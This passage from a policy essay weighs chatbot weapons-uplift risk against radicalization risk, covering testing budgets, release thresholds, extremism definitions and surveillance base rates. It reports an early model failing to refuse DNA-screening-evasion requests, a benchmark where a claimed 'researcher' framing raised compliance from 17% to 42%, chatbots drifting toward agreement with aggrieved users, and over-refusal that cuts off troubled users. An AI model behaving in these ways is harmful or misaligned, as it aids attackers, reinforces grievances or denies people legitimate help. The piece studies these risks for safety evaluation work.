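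Some philosophers object to letting a tiny chance of a vast harm outweigh almost anything else, a problem they call fanaticism. People are also worst at estimating these tiny probabilities. Nobody has the experience to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million, though the first implies ten times as many expected deaths.

The median is no better as a guide. Even at 1.5% a year, an epidemic takes 46 years to become more likely than not, so the median number of deaths over the next decade is zero. A government that planned for the median would never prepare for a pandemic, and a homeowner who did so would never buy fire insurance. The mean at least gives some weight to every outcome, which makes sense when the aim is to save as many lives as possible across many years and risks.

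Published estimates do not always make clear which of the two they use. Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year is the median of his simulations, whose 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (the logarithm of the figure follows a bell curve), the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. The median estimate from the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed his model was lower, at 8,000, but their ranges were similarly wide.

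To be consistent, an analyst who uses the mean estimate of deaths from epidemics when assessing weapons uplift should also use the mean for radicalization, even if the most likely number of deaths is zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that chatbots cause no terrorism deaths, a 40% chance that they cause 1% of them, and a 10% chance that they cause 10%. The mean is 1.4%, or 78 deaths a year.

The weapons figure is uncertain because it rests on forecasts of a deliberate epidemic, which has never happened, and another decade without one would hardly reduce that uncertainty. Deaths from radicalization are well documented, but nobody knows whether chatbots caused any of them. Better studies could reduce that uncertainty within a few years.

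The dispute about the tail affects this comparison mainly once safeguards are in place. Without safeguards, weapons help adds about 1,000 expected deaths a year even if every epidemic kills only 100,000 people. That is more than radicalization causes unless chatbots account for a large share of terrorism. With both safeguards, the same toll per epidemic yields only 100 expected deaths a year, so weapons help is clearly the larger risk only if epidemics are much deadlier.

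### The objection to putting numbers on it

Critics argue that such arithmetic makes guesses look precise. Terrorism comes in waves, attackers adapt to defenses, and governments keep many failed plots secret. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists think that someone there forms an intention to use it more than ten times a year. If the public record can be wrong by a factor of 30 for a well-known poison, an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic could be further off.

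Expert forecasts have not always helped. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq later used chlorine bombs, but the kind of mass-casualty attack most people feared did not happen. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on what the experts meant by an attack. Specialists using similar models have also reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

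The best reply is that a developer cannot avoid making the comparison. If it spends 50 times as much on weapons tests as on radicalization tests, it has acted on a view of how the two risks compare, even if nobody wrote that view down. Writing out the inputs lets a critic challenge a specific one. Righetti also argues for keeping such models simple, explaining the reasoning in words, and including experts who disagree.

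The objection weakens the break-even fractions less than the totals, because readers can use them without knowing the true fraction. Someone who thinks chatbots cause between 0.1% and 5% of terrorism deaths can conclude that this harm is smaller than the weapons risk before safeguards, without choosing a number in that range. But they cannot tell whether it is smaller than the residual weapons risk of 100 deaths, because the break-even point of 1.8% falls inside the range.

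## Choosing what kind of weight each risk should carry

In the middle estimate, help with weapons causes about 27 times as many expected deaths a year as radicalization. Money and staff go to particular tests and safeguards, so a developer should divide its testing budget based on how many deaths the next one would prevent and what it would cost, rather than on this ratio.

### What one more test is worth

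A test saves lives only if it uncovers a problem that somebody then fixes. The yearly benefit of one more test is roughly

deaths prevented = H × q × f

where H is the expected deaths from the risk, q is the chance that the test leads to a fix, and f is the share of the deaths that the fix prevents.

Suppose a developer already runs twenty weapons tests. One more might have a 2% chance of leading to a fix that prevents 0.5% of the deaths. With H at 5,000, that test would save an average of half a life a year. The developer's first serious test of long conversations with aggrieved users might have a 50% chance of leading to a fix that prevents 2% of the deaths. With H at 186, that test would save an average of 1.9 lives a year, almost four times as many, although radicalization is by far the smaller risk.

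These inputs are invented, and f is the least certain, because a better radicalization score may not mean less violence. A neglected risk may still have easy problems to solve, or people may neglect it because they don't know how to solve it. Both are partly true of radicalization. ISD needed only 180 conversations to find that the companion app Nomi drifts toward agreement, whereas the Boston laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. But no one knows whether making Nomi less agreeable would prevent an attack.

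Weapons tests also still reveal problems. Before release, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening, and OpenAI fixed the problem.

In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues more bluntly that speculative catastrophes take the attention and budgets while AI already helps people commit fraud, radicalize others and exploit children. But tests can't necessarily reduce a harm just because it is already happening, and some catastrophes may not have happened partly because people work to prevent them. He is also mainly criticizing work on AI escaping human control, so his argument applies less directly to tests for biological weapons.

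Testing for radicalization and testing for weapons uplift compete for money, engineers and the last few weeks before a release, but much less for specialists. A virologist cannot easily switch to judging conversations about misogyny, and someone who counsels former extremists cannot assess a laboratory protocol.

### Thresholds for weapons and rules for products

One position, close to OpenAI's practice, is to keep release thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and handle radicalization through rules for the finished product. The Frontier Model Forum reserves such thresholds for risks that meet conditions much like OpenAI's five criteria. It adds that countries generally recognize these risks, while culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. Governments can agree that terrorists should not have nerve agents far more easily than they can agree on which movements are extremist.

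Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, supplies another argument: capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has.

That is a good reason to put weapons first, but it weakens as models improve. Klempner warns that would-be attackers' capability no longer reliably lags behind their intent. If he is right, a lack of motive will increasingly be what prevents attacks, so each newly radicalized person will be more dangerous and there is reason to worry more about radicalization than before.

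Advocates of product rules start from consumer protection. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its planned online harms law immediately. Their two leading examples are OpenAI's failure to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the sexualized images the chatbot Grok made of women and children. Both are serious, but neither is evidence that chatbots radicalize people.

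Steel and colleagues argue more generally that weak protection is a company's choice, which a legal duty can change, because some chatbots in their audit withstood attacks that defeated others. They also think Canada's Bill C-34 is probably right to regulate the deployed system, because companies train the underlying models abroad, where Canada cannot reach them. But they add that regulating deployed systems cannot be the whole answer.

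The Center for Countering Digital Hate has a similar proposal for Europe. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), the center wants the European Union to treat large standalone chatbots as very large search engines, which would require their owners to assess and reduce risks under the Digital Services Act.

### Required tests of radicalization

ISD and the Christchurch Call Foundation think current testing starts too late, after a user has decided to do harm. A GNET analysis attributes this to counterterrorism policy's usual focus on hostile users, which misses chatbots that reinforce a grievance while working as their developers intended.

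Windeler and Rice offer a better benchmark to address three gaps they identify in earlier tests. Few tests follow long conversations, most examine requests for extremist material rather than the process of radicalization, and too few specialists in violent extremism check whether the simulated users are realistic. Dukić and colleagues go further by proposing that the law require testing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, would make developers test their systems in extended conversations in which a user's grievance escalates, their identity hardens or they consider acting. Developers would publish overall results, and independent auditors would have a legal right to examine high-risk systems.

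Dukić and colleagues have a strong case that these conversations go largely untested, but the link between test scores and violence is missing. If a regulator set a pass mark now, developers would train their models to meet it, and the test might turn out to reward the wrong replies, such as cold rejections that drive angry users away. Publishing the results carries less of this danger, since researchers could compare them with what happens to users and improve the test. It is also closer to what Dukić and colleagues propose, which is disclosure and auditing rather than a score that would block a release.

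### The same formal threshold for both

Nobody appears to have published an argument for giving radicalization the same formal release threshold as mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI came close in practice from 2023 to 2025, when its framework put persuasion on the same scale as CBRN weapons, and Google still has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of radicalization.

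Among critics of current practice, Hadley comes closest to arguing for equal weight. He notes that the US government's testing agreements with the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that officials assume terrorism falls under one of these. He wants all developers to test terrorist misuse "as a category in its own right", but this would not require them to hold back a model that reached a set score. His benchmark mostly measures help for people who already intend an attack, although he considers self-radicalization the greater concern.

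The best argument for equal thresholds is that they would give teams that study radicalization more power inside a company. When OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it paused training and accepted higher computing costs. A radicalization team without a threshold can only ask for such measures, and the company may put the launch date ahead of the team's concerns every time.

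But a threshold gives a team power only if a model can plausibly cross it and people trust the measurement. OpenAI's old critical level for persuasion was so extreme that a chatbot could have harmed many vulnerable users without approaching it. A lower level based on today's radicalization scores could lead the team to delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

### Matching the weight to the risk

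A release threshold suits a capability that testers can measure and a decision that a developer cannot take back. Help with biological weapons fits this description fairly well. The knowledge is part of the trained model, tests can detect at least some of it, and an epidemic would continue after the developer withdrew the model. The Frontier Model Forum also values the "if-then" form of these rules, which lets developers prepare for a danger that has not appeared yet without building every safeguard in advance.

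Radicalization risk depends much more on how a product behaves than weapons uplift does. A developer can change that behavior overnight by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, giving it a longer memory or making it more agreeable. A test done before the original release is little evidence of how the updated product will behave, so developers should repeat the test after each important change and monitor the product in use.

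For this purpose, comparing each version with the previous one works better than a fixed pass mark. Suppose 1 conversation in 30 goes badly with the current version, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if an update doubles that rate. That takes about 670 test conversations with each version, which simulated users can supply cheaply. The developer could then commit to explaining or reversing any clear decline. It could apply this rule without knowing how many attacks to expect at a given score, though it would still have to assume that a worse score is bad.

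Downloadable models are an exception because a developer cannot update copies that other people already have, which makes publishing one irreversible for radicalization risk too. A developer should therefore test how well such a model persuades people when instructed to recruit for a violent cause. Its default behavior matters less, since anyone who downloads the model can change that behavior.

The testing budget should follow the formula for the next test. Weapons evaluation needs steady funding because each new model may cross a threshold that the last one did not. For radicalization, money is now best spent finding out whether the scores predict anything in real users. Further tests become much more valuable if they do, and if they don't, the developer avoids years of spending on a meaningless measure.

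Safeguards need to differ as well. Refusal is often the right response to a request about making a pathogen, because the user may be unable to succeed without the information. When a user raises a grievance, however, refusing to discuss it does not resolve it. Dukić and colleagues make the same point about account bans, which may only postpone the harm if the user moves to another chatbot. They recommend that companies keep written criteria for risky conversations, involve mental health specialists, and direct users to support well before anyone considers calling the police.

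ThroughLine, a company that refers chatbot users in crisis to outside help, plans to do the same for people who show signs of extremism, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. In April the technology was still in testing and had no release date.

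OpenAI has chosen a blunter method. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such conversations. Ending the chat could keep a user's fixation from deepening, but it could also send an isolated person to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. OpenAI should measure which happens more often.

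Safeguards that stop chatbots from helping users plan violence may also weaken those users' motive. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can accelerate violent thinking as well as planning, and the magazine quotes the view that technical answers give plotters "a feeling of power".

Legal duties matter most for companies that would not act voluntarily. A voluntary framework at OpenAI or Google does not cover Gab's chatbot, Arya. Dukić and colleagues want stricter duties for the riskiest services and for any chatbot that people use as a companion, whatever its owner calls it. For weapons, the law should mainly make developers keep the commitments they have already published. For radicalization, it can require them to test, publish the results and monitor the product without setting a required score, since nobody can yet justify one.

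### Whose definition of extremism

A required test needs a definition of extremism, and any such definition is open to political dispute. Dukić and colleagues define it as advocating change in line with a belief in the superiority and dominance of one identity-based group over another, whether by violent or nonviolent means. This would cover a peaceful religious supremacist, but it might not cover Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic because he thought people should not have children. He does not seem to have been fighting for any identity group.

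RSIS faced a similar problem when it asked AI systems about Islamism and jihadism. Jihadists borrow from Islamist thought, but not all Islamists endorse violence. A test that penalized every sympathetic sentence about Islamism would mark down accurate answers and treat many peaceful believers as suspects.

Testers can avoid much of the dispute by scoring whether a reply justifies violence or dehumanizes people, whatever its ideology. But they would miss some of the early conversations that ISD most wants to study, in which a chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory long before anyone mentions violence. A company can reasonably use the broader definition in its own research, but a government that attached penalties to it would be deciding which lawful opinions a chatbot may support.

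That is the core of the free expression objection. Much of what Arya wrote was ugly but probably legal, and encouraging someone to join a protest is ordinary politics. American courts have not yet settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, and that protection is one of OpenAI's arguments in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A duty to test and publish restricts speech much less than a duty to refuse. It still puts pressure on developers, who may make their models avoid politics altogether if a critical headline hurts them more than a dull answer.

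### Honest people who ask about violence

Stricter safeguards also affect users who mean no harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI's new limits on information about past mass attacks apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking, even if the details are available elsewhere online. The limits cover reconstructions of attacks, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, and detailed comparisons of the harm. A journalist investigating how a killer bought his rifle will therefore get less help, though a student can presumably still ask why an attack happened.

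There is evidence for ignoring the user's stated reason, even though doing so sounds unfair. In Hadley's benchmark, models complied with 17% of requests that openly stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher, which anyone can do. Developers could verify some researchers and give them fuller access, but this would help universities and newspapers more than an independent writer or a curious survivor.

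Troubled users may lose the most when a chatbot refuses to discuss violent thoughts. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot because he is ashamed to tell anyone else. If it ends the conversation, he learns to keep the thoughts to himself. Every radicalization test should therefore include people who want help and count it as a failure when the chatbot cuts them off.

### One correct flag in 1,100

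After release, a company can monitor samples of conversations with the names removed to see whether its product is getting worse, as Dukić and colleagues recommend. It could instead search everybody's conversations for dangerous individuals, but that is surveillance, and it runs into an arithmetical problem even when the detector is good.

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is dangerous. A detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10 million users, the results are:

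| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Of the 100,089 people flagged, 90 are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,100. If only 1 user in a million were dangerous, about 1 in 11,000 of the people flagged would be. For half of the flags to be right in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000.

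Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers also recognize 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly pass on 1% of the others, 81 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones remain, so 1 in 13 is dangerous. A second, equally accurate review would leave 73 dangerous people and 10 harmless ones. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same text that the detector misclassified. Each stage also misses some dangerous people, so after both reviews 27 of the original 100 have slipped through.

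Among 800 million users, the detector would flag about 8 million. At ten minutes each, the first review alone would take about 670 people working full-time for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

OpenAI does use several stages. Its *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a limited number of cases are investigated further, and that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The looser criteria that O'Leary described after Tumbler Ridge will bring in more people who were venting, writing fiction or asking for help.

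Many users object to any such review. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, describes the furious reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report some of them. The interviewer in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), a conversation with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, notes that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds. People who know a company may call the police might stop confiding in its chatbot, including some whom it could have talked down.

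Automated flags should not go straight to the police. If only 1 flag in 1,100 is correct, officers would spend nearly all their time on harmless people, and some of those visits would go badly. A flag can still justify an easy response that does little damage if the flag is wrong, such as a more careful reply or a counselor's phone number. A conversation should be reported to the police only after a person has read it and found a specific reason to expect violence soon. Dukić and colleagues want the law to define narrowly when a conversation warrants a report, borrowing from the rules on when a doctor may break a patient's confidence but without giving AI companies all of a doctor's duties.

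Users also need a remedy for mistakes. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that users can appeal actions against their accounts and that the company will reverse wrong decisions, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The imaginary detector in the example raised millions of flags, so OpenAI's filtering must be far more selective, but we don't know whether it selects the right people. OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful figures the report could include are how many referrals the police judged credible and how many later attackers OpenAI had flagged but not reported.
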